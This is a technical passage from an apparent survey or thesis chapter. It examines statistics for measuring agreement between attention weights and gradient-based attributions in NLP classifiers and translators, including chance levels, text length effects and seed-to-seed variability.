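Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, retrained Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and compared its attention with gradients. They used Pearson's r because they agreed with earlier critics that low-ranked words distort rank correlations. Their values are much higher than Jain and Wallace's, but part of the difference comes from using r instead of Kendall's τ. If two scores followed a joint normal distribution, τ would equal (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.65 would correspond to a τ of 0.45. The table uses this conversion as a rough guide, although real word scores are rarely normal.

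| Dataset | r, Kitada and Iyatomi | τ implied by r | τ, Jain and Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .65 | .45 | .38–.40 |
| AG News | .82 | .61 | .35–.42 |
| IMDB | .79 | .58 | .37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | .89 | .70 | .08–.13 |

The scale accounts for most of the difference on SST but little of it on 20 Newsgroups, which has the lowest τ and the highest r. A likely reason is that both methods give very high scores to a few words about baseball or hockey, while the order of the other hundred words is almost arbitrary. The comparison isn't exact, because Kitada and Iyatomi trained new networks on different splits of the data.

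Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, avoided that problem by computing both statistics for the same scores. For two saliency methods in a BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, τ was 0.35 and r was 0.54 on SST, almost exactly the difference the conversion predicts. On IMDB, τ was 0.28 and r was 0.60, while the conversion predicts a τ of 0.41. Noise in the tail probably lowers τ on long reviews, but a higher value is not in itself a reason to prefer Pearson's correlation.

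Jukić and colleagues illustrate their case with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is −0.43 and Pearson's r is 0.99. If only "great" matters, 0.99 is the better summary. But that value depends entirely on "great", and r would be −1 for the other six words alone.

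Pearson's correlation also depends on how a researcher expresses the scores. Replacing β with its log-odds in the six-word review lowers r with attention from 0.92 to 0.88, while τ stays the same. Statistics based on score sizes can also disagree about whether a change to a model improved agreement. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to have more varied hidden states, Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients rose on drug-reaction tweets, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence got worse. On SNLI, the correlation fell but the divergence improved.

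### Counting the words that people would look at

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work what they counted as disagreement between explanations. Participants typically looked at the top five to ten features. Twenty-one saw disagreement when two methods gave different top features, 19 when a top feature had opposite signs, and 18 when the top features came in a different order. Twenty-four thought raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

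That last answer is a stronger objection to Jensen–Shannon divergence than to Pearson's correlation, which ignores differences in overall scale. But Pearson's correlation still assumes a linear relationship between the scores, which LIME coefficients and Shapley values may not have.

From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures:

- Feature agreement: the share of the top k words that both methods have in common.
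- Rank agreement: the share of the top k that both methods include at the same position.
- Sign agreement: the share that both include with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign.
- Rank correlation: Spearman's ρ over a chosen set of words.
- Pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs in that set that both methods order the same way.

Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (1 + τ)/2, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as τ over the same words. Pairwise rank agreement between attention and the probe in the six-word review is 13/15. With k = 2, their feature agreement is 1 because both methods pick "dull" and "waste", but their rank agreement is 0 because they rank the two words in opposite orders.

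Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to an LSTM that classified AG News texts. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input was 0.61. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features.

This description overstates the problem, because one small change can reduce rank agreement to 0. Suppose two methods rank 44 words in the same order, except that the word ranked twelfth by the first method is ranked first by the second, which shifts the other 11 words down one position each. For the top 11 words, feature agreement is 10/11 but rank agreement is 0, and τ over all 44 words is 0.98. A low rank agreement shows that exact positions differ, which matters only to someone who relies on them.

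### Choosing how many words to count

Measures of top words depend on k, the number of words counted as top. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied the choice of k with six attribution methods, including LIME and several based on gradients, applied to a DistilBERT model trained on e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, annotators marked the words that justified each label, with an average of four words per sentence pair and a standard deviation of three.

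Their measure, agreement@k, ignores words that no method selects. For each remaining word it computes the share of methods that selected it, then averages these shares. With two methods, the lowest possible value is 0.5, because every word that counts has at least one of the two behind it. If f is the number of shared words divided by the average number that each method selected, then

agreement@k = 1 / (2 − f)

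A value of 0.61 may look like agreement on most words, but it corresponds to an overlap of about 36%.

In one study, agreement changed with k, the number of top words compared, and the change differed between pairs of methods. LIME and Partition SHAP stood out most when k was small, while pairs with low or medium agreement came closer together as k grew. A ranking of methods by agreement can therefore depend on k, which many studies set without much justification.

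Kamp and colleagues avoid a fixed k by selecting the peaks in each text, which are the words that score above the text's average and higher than both neighbours. If the last word has to exceed only its one neighbour, attention in the six-word review has a single peak at "waste", and saliency has peaks at "film" and "waste". The number of selected words therefore varies with the text and the method, and two adjacent words cannot both be selected, even if both have high scores.

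Dynamic selection raised word-level agreement by at most 0.02 over k = 4 for pairs that included gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, the two methods that had agreed least with the others. Even this small gain is doubtful, because these two methods had the most peaks, about seven per text on average, and methods that select more words overlap more by chance. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the same researchers, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, compared each method with a randomly shuffled version of its own scores. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with its shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59).

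### Negative scores and ties

Negative scores partly caused the extra peaks, because they lower the average and so words with small positive scores can pass the threshold. When Kamp and colleagues used the average of the positive scores instead, the number of words Integrated Gradients selected fell from 7.3 to 3.5, and all six methods agreed with one another more than with their shuffled scores.

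Jain and Wallace remove the signs of scores before ranking, while Krishna and colleagues choose the top words by absolute size and check the signs separately. Suppose saliency in the six-word review were −0.20 for "film". Attention and saliency would still have the same top three words by size, so feature agreement would be 1. If attention counts as positive, sign agreement would be 2/3. But attention has no sign, so the lower score comes from the convention of counting it as positive, not from a disagreement about the direction of the effect.

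Ties cause a different problem, because they can keep τ well below 1 even when attention fits a person's marks perfectly. Suppose a person marks "dull" and "waste" in the review and leaves the other words unmarked. Attention ranks both marked words above the rest, but only 8 of the 15 pairs contain one marked and one unmarked word. Dividing by all pairs gives a τ of 8/15 (0.53). A common correction, τ_b, divides by the square root of the product of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings, which gives 8/√(15 × 8), or 0.73.

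Ties are common in human annotations because, with three annotators, a word's score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In their 2023 study, Kamp and colleagues broke these ties at random, which adds variation to the results. Sparse attention also creates many ties at zero. Ordinary attention weights rarely tie, so correcting for ties matters less in the main comparisons between attention and gradients.

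Ties can also inflate 𝒜. The definition counts only words with a strictly higher score, so if one method gives every word the same score, 𝒜 is 1 whatever the other method ranks first. The probe's scores are nearly tied when a network is very confident. In their task of finding the symbol "1", Snell and colleagues compared log-odds because β was close to 1 at every position. Log-odds keep distinct values in the same order but preserve differences that rounding might otherwise erase.

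### Single words or phrases

Two methods can give their highest scores to different words in the same part of a sentence. In the six-word review, attention peaks at "waste" and the probe at "dull", so they disagree on the top word. They agree completely if we count the phrase "a dull waste" as one unit.

Kamp and colleagues (2024) tested whether much of the disagreement on e-SNLI arises because methods select different words in the same phrase. They used a parser to split the texts, which averaged 24.4 tokens, into an average of 15.3 short phrases, or spans. They counted a span as selected if a method selected at least one word in it. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships", and gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of these. Such mismatches lower word-level agreement even though both methods identify the same phrase.

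With dynamic selection, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Kamp and colleagues compare these values with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, which assume that each method selects only four tokens, although dynamic selection usually chooses more. The shuffled scores provide a fairer baseline because they keep the number of peaks similar. Averaged over the six methods, that baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, so the advantage over chance is about 0.03 in both cases, rather than 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans. The higher agreement on spans therefore seems to come mostly from having fewer, larger units to match.

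Counting spans is reasonable when the exact word is unimportant, although the mismatches between nouns and determiners are still real. It is less suitable when one word in a phrase changes the meaning. If one method highlights "not" and another highlights "good" in "not good", they explain a sentiment classifier differently, but a span measure would count them as agreeing.

### What recent studies report

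Recent studies of token attribution still rely heavily on whole-list statistics, such as Kendall's tau in *Contrast-CAT* and Spearman's correlation in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Both studies test how much an explanation changes, so small changes in the order of unimportant words can make a stable explanation look unstable.

*XU-RS* limits this noise by ranking whole sections of a question, which are far fewer than its tokens, and separately checking the overlap of the top 20 tokens. Neither test would detect a reordering of those 20 tokens within a section, so the most important token could change without affecting the result.

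## Chance levels, sentence length and comparison across datasets

The same score on the same agreement statistic can mean different things for a 17-word sentence and a 180-word review. Scores on short texts vary more by chance, and some statistics also have a higher chance level on them. Datasets also differ in how closely two copies of the same model agree. If two copies rarely rank the same word highest, attention is unlikely to match the top word from another network's score much more often.

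### How length affects tau

For Kendall's tau, the chance level is 0 at every length, because a random ranking puts each pair of words in the right order half the time. The spread around 0 does depend on length. If one of two rankings of n words is random and there are no ties,

variance of τ = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The τ of a single text is significant at the 5% level only if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0, because about 95% of random values lie within that range. For a 19-word sentence, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.33. For a 179-word review, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10.

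The table applies the formula to the average text lengths in Jain and Wallace's study. The last column gives the share of texts for which they found a significant correlation between attention and gradients in the BiLSTM.

| Dataset | Average length | Standard deviation of random τ | 5% threshold | Significant texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | .20 | .39 | 46–57% |
| SST | 19 | .17 | .33 | 58–59% |
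| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | .16 | .32 | 74–77% |
| AG News | 36 | .12 | .23 | 81–93% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | .06 | .12 | 31–48% |
| IMDB | 179 | .05 | .10 | 99–100% |
| CNN | 761 | .02 | .05 | 99% |

The average τ was almost the same on SST and IMDB, just under 0.4. On SST, that average is barely above the threshold, and τ varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put 61–63% of sentences above the threshold, close to the 58–59% that Jain and Wallace found. On IMDB, the threshold is almost four standard deviations below the average, so nearly every review exceeds it.

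The same calculation does not match the reported result for the first bAbI task. At the listed length of 8 tokens, the threshold would be 0.57 and about 4% of stories would pass, but Jain and Wallace report 46%. The texts they scored were probably longer than 8 tokens.

The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for τ between random rankings of 19 words, and the observed standard deviation across SST sentences was 0.19 to 0.21. A τ of 0.1 in one sentence and 0.5 in another is therefore weak evidence that attention works worse in the first.

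In very short texts, a high τ can arise by chance. For the six words of "the film was a dull waste", the τ between attention and the probe is 11/15, or 0.73. Of the 720 possible orders of six words, 40 give a τ at least this far from 0. A random ranking would therefore reach that level 5.6% of the time, so the result just misses significance at the 5% level.

Averages over many texts are far more reliable. If the rankings were random, the average τ for the 863 negative SST sentences would usually fall within 0.011 of 0. Even the lowest average in the study, 0.08 for 151 posts about baseball, is about eight times the corresponding limit of 0.010. Attention and gradients therefore agree more than they would by chance on every dataset. The share of texts with a significant τ adds little except information about text length.

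### The chance level of top-5% agreement

Top-5% agreement (𝒜) has a chance level that depends on length. Take the top word of one method. If the other method ranks the L words at random, this word is equally likely to land in any of L places. It passes the test if fewer than 0.05 × L words rank above it, which allows the first ⌈0.05L⌉ places, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Therefore

chance level of 𝒜 = ⌈0.05L⌉ / L

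A 17-word sentence allows one place, so the chance level is 1/17, or 5.9%. At 20 words, the chance level falls to 5%. A 21-word sentence allows a second place, which raises it to 2/21, or 9.5%. A 178-word review allows nine places, so its chance level is 5.1%.

Snell and colleagues report random baselines of 8.39% for SST and 5.30% for IMDB. Because each baseline is an average over texts of many lengths, both are higher than the chance level at the median length, and the gap is large on SST. For example, three sentences of 8, 17 and 26 words have chance levels of 12.5%, 5.9% and 7.7%, which average 8.7%. Rounding up adds about half a place per text, so a rough rule for mixed lengths is 0.05 + 0.5/L. This gives 5.3% for IMDB and 6.3% for AG News, where Snell and colleagues report 6.2%. The rule is too high for translation (8.3% on Multi30k, against a reported 7.1%), probably because longer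 sentences have more output words and therefore count more often in the average.

A standard correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

corrected 𝒜 = (𝒜 − chance) / (1 − chance)

The next table applies it to attention (α) and β^uf, the lexical probe from a network trained with equal attention. The last column is calculated from Snell and colleagues' figures and is not in their paper. All values are percentages.

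| Dataset | 𝒜(α, β^uf) | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 65.1 | 5.1 | 63.2 |
| IMDB | 52.6 | 5.3 | 49.9 |
| Amazon | 52.0 | 5.8 | 49.1 |
| AG News | 39.2 | 6.2 | 35.2 |
| SST | 19.9 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Yelp | 17.6 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| IWSLT14, German–English | 35.8 | 6.5 | 31.3 |
| Multi30k, English–German | 31.0 | 7.1 | 25.7 |
| News, Italian–Portuguese | 29.1 | 6.2 | 24.5 |

The correction removes SST's small lead over Yelp, which came entirely from the higher chance level of short sentences. But it widens the gap between IMDB and SST from 33 points to 37, so chance cannot explain SST's low score. A likelier reason is that the test is stricter on short texts, which the correction does not address. No rule can keep both the number of allowed places and the chance level constant across text lengths. Requiring an exact match everywhere, for example, would make the test equally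 strict, but chance would then be 5.9% at 17 words and 0.6% at 178.

In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) argue for this correction in genetics. They study models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and measure how much the highest-scoring part of the stretch overlaps the short pattern the protein is known to recognise. In a window of 512 DNA letters, chance overlap ranges from 1.2% to 4.3%, depending only on the length of the pattern.

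They argue that correcting for chance overturns an earlier classification of five proteins, in which GATA1 counted as a partial failure. But GATA1 already had the second-highest raw score in their own models (0.502), and it stayed second after correction (0.479). The correction made a real difference only for the two proteins with raw scores of about 0.01, which turned out to be no better than chance. It also matters for text, where it lowers SST's score by more than a third and IMDB's by a twentieth.

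The chance levels of other overlap measures also fall as sentences get longer. If two methods each select 16% of the words at random, the expected agreement@k is about 0.54, the baseline that Kamp and colleagues obtained by shuffling. If they each select four words out of 180, it is 0.51.

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) measures agreement with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that both methods select divided by the number that at least one selects. It estimates chance by drawing random sets of words. On SST, an LSTM's attention and a decision-tree model's feature scores overlapped less than random sets did when only the top one or two words were compared.

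Lai and colleagues also found that similarity mostly fell as texts got longer, and that this relation was stronger when they counted more top words. Chance would produce both effects to some extent. Two random sets of 5 words from a 20-word text have an expected similarity of about 0.15, compared with 0.04 for two random sets of 10 words from a 135-word text. The drop with length is larger when the sets are larger. Subtracting the chance level for each text would show how much of the relation remains.

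### Baselines stronger than random order

A random ranking gives every word the same chance of coming first, but real methods favour some words and positions whatever the model has learned. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured these biases by fine-tuning two transformers on randomly labelled data, which left nothing to learn. The data were artificial sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas. They repeated the fine-tuning with ten seeds and recorded the position of the top-ranked token under each of six attribution methods.

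On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the resulting distribution of positions and an even one for BERT, one of the transformers, was 0.39 to 0.53 with the plain gradient and 0.15 to 0.24 with LIME. The plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions. Simulated models that selected positions at random could not reproduce the differences between seeds.

Such preferences can create agreement by themselves. Suppose two methods each rank the first word highest in 30% of 20-word texts, regardless of what the word is, and otherwise choose evenly among the other 19 words. They will pick the same top word 11.6% of the time, more than twice the 5% expected from random order. Shuffling each method's scores would not reveal this, because it also removes the preference for the first position.

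Researchers have used several stricter baselines, though mostly outside the comparison of attention with saliency:

- **Position.** Han and Kim simulated chance overlap using the places where the patterns actually occur, usually near the middle of the window. For one protein this raised the chance level from 3.9% to 7.0%.
- **Word frequency.** *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (2016) compared an attention model's predictions of which kinds of words people look at with predictions from word frequency alone. The correlations with human readers were very similar, although the model's numerical errors were smaller.
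- **An untrained model.** *More Than Words* (2021) compares the top-scored words of a trained model with those of an untrained one. High overlap counts against the attribution method, since its scores then reflect little of what the model learned.
- **Unrelated items.** *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tests whether separate training runs find the same groups of related tokens for a given pair of words. Its main method recovered 72–75% of the shared tokens, while groups belonging to unrelated pairs recovered less than 2%.

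Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, found that word importance correlates strongly with both word length and frequency. Two scores could therefore agree because both favour rare words. To check, a researcher could rank each text's words by rarity and measure how well that ranking alone agrees with attention.

The closest equivalent of the unrelated-items test would be to compare one review's attention weights with the gradient scores of another review of the same length. Because the words differ, any agreement above what random ordering would give would have to come from both methods tending to give high scores to the same positions.

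Snell and colleagues compare 𝒜 only with random order, but their frozen network can serve as a stricter baseline, because its attention layer, the only part that was trained, still learned from the labels. The advantage of β^uf over random order is 11 points on SST and 60 on 20 Newsgroups. When the baseline is instead how often the frozen network's attention agreed with normal attention, the advantage falls to 6 points on SST and 46 on 20 Newsgroups.

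### Agreement between copies of the same model

Agreement scores have chance as their lower reference point. Perfect agreement is rarely a realistic target, because two copies of a model trained from different random starts often attend to different words. If the copies agree on the top word in only 30% of texts, 25% agreement between attention and a score from another network is close to the most one could expect. This ceiling applies to β^uf, which comes from a separate network, but not to attention and saliency in the same network, since both depend on what that network happened to learn.

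Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave almost the same predictions, but did not show how much the weights vary between training runs. In 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter introduced a baseline for this variation. They trained eight copies of each classifier from different seeds and compared their attention by Jensen–Shannon divergence. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

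Their other baseline was the classifier retrained with equal attention. They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups because learned attention barely improved the classifiers there. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. The drops were larger on IMDB (from 0.902 to 0.879) and the anaemia summaries (from 0.938 to 0.899), and largest on the diabetes summaries.

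In these results, attention weights were less stable where the model needed attention more. The SST classifier hardly needed attention and had stable weights, while the diabetes classifier gained the most from attention and had unstable weights for one class. A study therefore needs both baselines.

An experiment with transformers suggests that the instability for patients without diabetes may arise because the model has nothing definite to attend to. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a model per task and kept those with equivalent accuracy. In one task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the copies gave almost identical explanations. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, only the absence of "John" identified the second class, and stability for that class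 fell to about 0.7.

This figure is the average correlation between one copy's scores and the mean of all the others. Taking that mean removes much of the noise. If all the copies are equally similar, the figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between any two of them.

Loncour and colleagues also found that stability differed significantly between scientific abstracts, which averaged 148 tokens, and press articles, which averaged 339. They suspect that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but acknowledge that length or language could also explain the difference.

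The stability of word rankings also depends on how researchers make the copies. Fine-tuned copies start from the same pretrained weights, so they tend to be more alike than networks trained from scratch. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, 14.5% of adjacent word pairs had an unstable order across five fine-tuning runs on a version of SST. For copies made by randomly changing the weights, 88% of adjacent pairs switched order in more than a tenth of the copies.

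Some methods give different scores each time they are run on the same network and text. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reran LIME on the same texts and measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. LIME scored 0.14, so it is unlikely to agree well with any other method.

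Rankings can also hide this kind of variation. When *XU-RS* increased the number of samples in its calculation, the token rankings had a median correlation of 0.995 with the earlier ones, but the scores changed by about 16%, more than the 10% the paper had set as acceptable.

Retraining can change an agreement score too. Snell and colleagues retrained their classifiers for a side experiment, so they reported the agreement between β^uf and the bag-of-words probe twice. On four of the six datasets, the two values differed by two points or less. On SST, the score rose from 34% to 39%, and on Amazon reviews it fell from 77% to 53%. The Amazon validation set has 4,000 reviews, so sampling error is below one point and cannot explain the drop. A difference of a few points between datasets therefore means little when each score comes from a single training run.

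The ceiling on agreement with attention can be very low. On the spam messages that Snell and colleagues left out of their tables, attention hardly correlated between two copies of the model, so no other score could have matched both. The messages had a median length of 13 words, and the training set contained only 4,691 different words. Omitting the dataset was reasonable in a test of how attention develops, because there was no stable outcome to explain. But it was one of only seven classification datasets, and without it the main results don't show that attention can be this unstable.

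### Contextualised agreement

Snell and colleagues knew that text length and random seeds make 𝒜 hard to interpret, so they also converted it into an accuracy. Contextualised agreement (ξ) compares the agreement between two scores with the agreement between a finished model and a partly trained copy:

1. Train a model until it stops improving, and record its attention weights α.
2. Train a second copy from a different seed, stopping at intervals to record its attention weights and its accuracy.
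3. At each stop, compute 𝒜 between α and the copy's attention.
4. Find the first stop where this value is higher than 𝒜(u, v), the agreement between the two scores of interest.
5. The copy's accuracy at that stop is ξ(u, v).

On IMDB, 𝒜(α, β^uf) was 53%. The second copy's attention first exceeded 53% agreement with the finished model's when the copy reached 87% accuracy, compared with a final accuracy of 90%. So β^uf agreed with the finished model's attention about as well as a nearly finished model's attention would.

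The table gives the results for attention and β^uf. For translation, accuracy is the share of output words that the model predicts correctly. The last column instead uses BLEU, which scores how closely whole translations match a human reference, from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | 𝒜(α, β^uf) | ξ | Final accuracy | ξ and final score in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 53 | 87 | 90 | |
| AG News | 39 | 94 | 96 | |
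| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 91 | 94 | |
| Amazon | 52 | 82 | 90 | |
| Yelp | 18 | 90 | 96 | |
| SST | 20 | 78 | 84 | |
| Multi30k | 31 | 43 | 66 | 11 of 38 |
| IWSLT14 | 36 | 36 | 67 | 7 of 33 |
| News, Italian–Portuguese | 29 | 22 | 55 | 1 of 25 |
| News, English–Dutch | 36 | 19 | 63 | 1 of 29 |
| News, English–Portuguese | 36 | 19 | 68 | 1 of 37 |

The main advantage of ξ is that both agreement values come from the same texts and the same test, so length affects them equally. SST's 𝒜 of 20% is well below IMDB's 53%, but its ξ of 78 out of 84 is much closer to IMDB's 87 out of 90.

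Accuracy is hard to compare across tasks because chance levels differ. Guessing between two classes gets about half the answers right on balanced data, so the useful range on IMDB is 50 to 90. Measured from chance, IMDB's 87 is 93% of the way up its range and SST's 78 is 84% of the way up its own. A translator choosing among thousands of words would score near zero by guessing. Comparing "87 of 90" with "22 of 55" therefore exaggerates the difference between tasks.

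In translation, attention also settles long before the model becomes accurate. For English–Portuguese, when the second copy's accuracy was only 28%, its attention already agreed with the finished model's for more than 65% of output words. A low ξ in translation partly reflects this early settling and does not show that 𝒜 is low.

The translation results look much weaker by BLEU than by word accuracy. On Multi30k, ξ is about two-thirds of the final score by word accuracy but less than a third by BLEU. On the three news datasets, ξ corresponds to a practically useless translator, with a BLEU score of about 1. Snell and colleagues preferred word accuracy because a half-trained translator compounds its own mistakes when it writes a whole sentence. This is a fair reason, but the choice of metric determines whether β^uf appears to match a moderately good translator or a very bad one.

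The intervals between stops are also too wide to distinguish many of the results. Snell and colleagues tested the classifiers every 250 steps for most of training, and the translators every 2,000. On IMDB, agreement values of 53%, 60% and 62% all give a ξ of 86.81, and on Multi30k, values of 27%, 31% and 34% all give 43.45.

On 20 Newsgroups, a difference of only two posts changed ξ by almost seven points. Attention agreed with β^uf in 65.08% of the 796 validation posts, for a ξ of 91.16, and saliency agreed with it in 64.82%, for a ξ of 84.57.

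A higher 𝒜 can give a lower ξ, because accuracy fluctuates near the end of training. On Yelp, an 𝒜 of 75% gives a ξ of 95.22, while 59% gives 95.31. ξ also depends on the choice of statistic. For attention and β^uf on 20 Newsgroups, it falls from 91 to 61 when τ replaces 𝒜.

The same results can also be used to estimate limits on seed-to-seed agreement, which Snell and colleagues do not report directly. An asterisk beside a ξ value appears to mean that the second copy never agreed with the finished model more than the two scores agreed with each other. On SST, the copy's agreement passed 25% but apparently never 34%, so the ceiling lies between these values. The table gives such limits for all six classification datasets. Its last column gives the position of 𝒜 between chance and the ceiling, calculated as (𝒜 − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

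| Dataset | 𝒜(α, β^uf) | Chance | Seed-to-seed agreement | Position between chance and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 6 | 62–77 | 65–82% |
| AG News | 39 | 6 | 48–55 | 68–79% |
| SST | 20 | 8 | 25–34 | 46–68% |
| IMDB | 53 | 5 | over 82 | under 62% |
| Yelp | 18 | 6 | over 75 | under 17% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 5 | over 65 | under 100% |

SST and Yelp both scored 12.5% after correcting for chance alone. When the correction also accounts for the ceiling, SST may score as high as IMDB, while Yelp scores far lower. Short sentences and unstable attention can explain much of the low score on SST. On Yelp, two copies of the model usually agree on the top word, so the low score needs another explanation.

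A ceiling of 25–34% on SST seems to conflict with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that attention there was stable across seeds, but the two studies trained different networks and used different statistics. If the two highest-weighted words have weights of 0.21 and 0.20 in one copy of a network and the reverse in another, the divergence between the copies is almost zero, yet their top words differ. The overall distribution of attention on SST could therefore be stable across seeds even if the top word often changes.

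### Reporting agreement so that others can compare it

A study that wants its agreement scores compared with results from other datasets should give more than an average. The following would cover most of the problems above:

- the distribution of text lengths, with results for separate length bands, so that readers can compare 20-word texts with other 20-word texts
- the chance level, calculated for each text and then averaged
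- for τ, the average and its spread across texts, with a confidence interval for the average
- at least one baseline that preserves preferences for certain positions or for rare words
- seed-to-seed agreement between finished models, by the same statistic and separately for each class
- the range of the agreement score itself over several training runs
- for methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, their agreement with themselves when rerun

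The most important of these figures can be reported on one line. For attention and β^uf on SST, agreement is 20%, compared with 8% by chance and 25–34% between seeds, and the median length is 17 words. On IMDB, agreement is 53%, compared with 5% by chance and over 82% between seeds, and the median length is 178 words.

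## Whether methods that agree more are also more accurate

Chance levels and seed-to-seed ceilings make agreement scores easier to compare, but they don't show whether a heat map accurately reflects what the model used. Researchers have looked for a link between agreement and accuracy by retraining models so that methods agree more, and by testing methods with measures other than agreement.

### Making hidden states more distinct

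Mohankumar and colleagues raised agreement by penalising LSTMs for having similar hidden states. When the states are similar, the attention weights hardly matter, because the weighted average of the states points in much the same direction whatever the weights are. For example, a two-class model with output weights (2, −2) might give the two words of a text attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), swapping the attention weights changes the probability of the positive class only from 0.86 to 0.90. If the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes it from 0.83 to 0.17.

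Across 14 tasks, the penalty raised the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients by an average of 64.84%. This is an average of relative increases, so tasks that started near zero dominate it. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task and from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora question pairs. Without these two tasks, the average increase is about 33%. The mean correlation over all 14 tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

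To test accuracy, the researchers erased hidden states in order of attention, highest first, until the model's decision changed. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision changed only after a large share of the states had been erased, while the retrained LSTM's changed much sooner. The benefit of retraining was less clear in two other kinds of task. Decisions about paraphrases changed late, which the researchers attributed to the model's need for the whole sentence. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decision changed quickly, because its attention fell on the answer words. The two tasks with the largest relative rises in agreement are of these kinds.

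In another test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could predict almost as well as from the full text. Accurate attention should favour these words. The last column below shows these words' share of the attention divided by their share of the text, so a value of 1 means no preference.

| Dataset | Correlation with gradients, before and after | Attention on the selected words, before and after |
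|---|---|---|
| SST | .71, .83 | 1.5, 3.6 |
| IMDB | .80, .89 | 2.2, 4.5 |
| Yelp | .55, .79 | 2.5, 3.6 |
| Amazon | .43, .77 | 2.1, 1.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | .72, .96 | 2.9, 5.1 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | .65, .80 | 1.3, 2.5 |
| Discharge summaries, anaemia | .63, .72 | 3.2, 3.1 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | .65, .76 | 1.6, 2.3 |

Correlation between methods and attention to the selected words both improved on six of the eight datasets, which is some evidence that agreement and accuracy rose together. But Amazon reviews had the largest rise in correlation and the only clear fall in attention to the selected words. Across the eight datasets, larger gains in agreement did not go with larger gains in attention to those words.

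Some of the extra agreement may also result from how the gradient is calculated. If the penalty makes each hidden state depend less on neighbouring words, a word's gradient is closer to being a multiple of its attention weight, as in the averaging encoder.

Kitada and Iyatomi tried another training change, teaching the model to withstand the small change to its attention scores that would hurt the prediction most at each step. On SST, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.88. They ran no deletion test, so the result doesn't show that the heat maps became more accurate. A control experiment with random changes raised the F1 score on SST from 79.3 to 81.9 but lowered the correlation to 0.53, so attention and gradients can agree less in a better classifier. They suspect that the random changes smoothed out the gradients.

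### Easy texts and ambiguous texts

Making hidden states less similar might also increase agreement between saliency methods. Jukić and colleagues tried the same similarity penalty and a second one, called tying, which penalizes the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its word. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the SHAP version of each, but not attention. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between these methods.

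| Dataset | BiLSTM, ordinary | Similarity penalty | Tying | DistilBERT, ordinary | Similarity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .65 | .90 | .86 | .28 | .27 | .60 |
| IMDB | .72 | .64 | .80 | .36 | .42 | .51 |
| Subjective or objective | .66 | .70 | .88 | .31 | .48 | .57 |
| Type of question | .52 | .98 | .93 | .35 | .34 | .53 |

Tying raised agreement in every case, including when measured by Kendall's tau. The similarity penalty was less reliable. It lowered the correlation for the BiLSTM on IMDB and barely changed it for DistilBERT on two datasets. Jukić and colleagues credit both penalties with a positive effect, but the results support that claim reliably only for tying.

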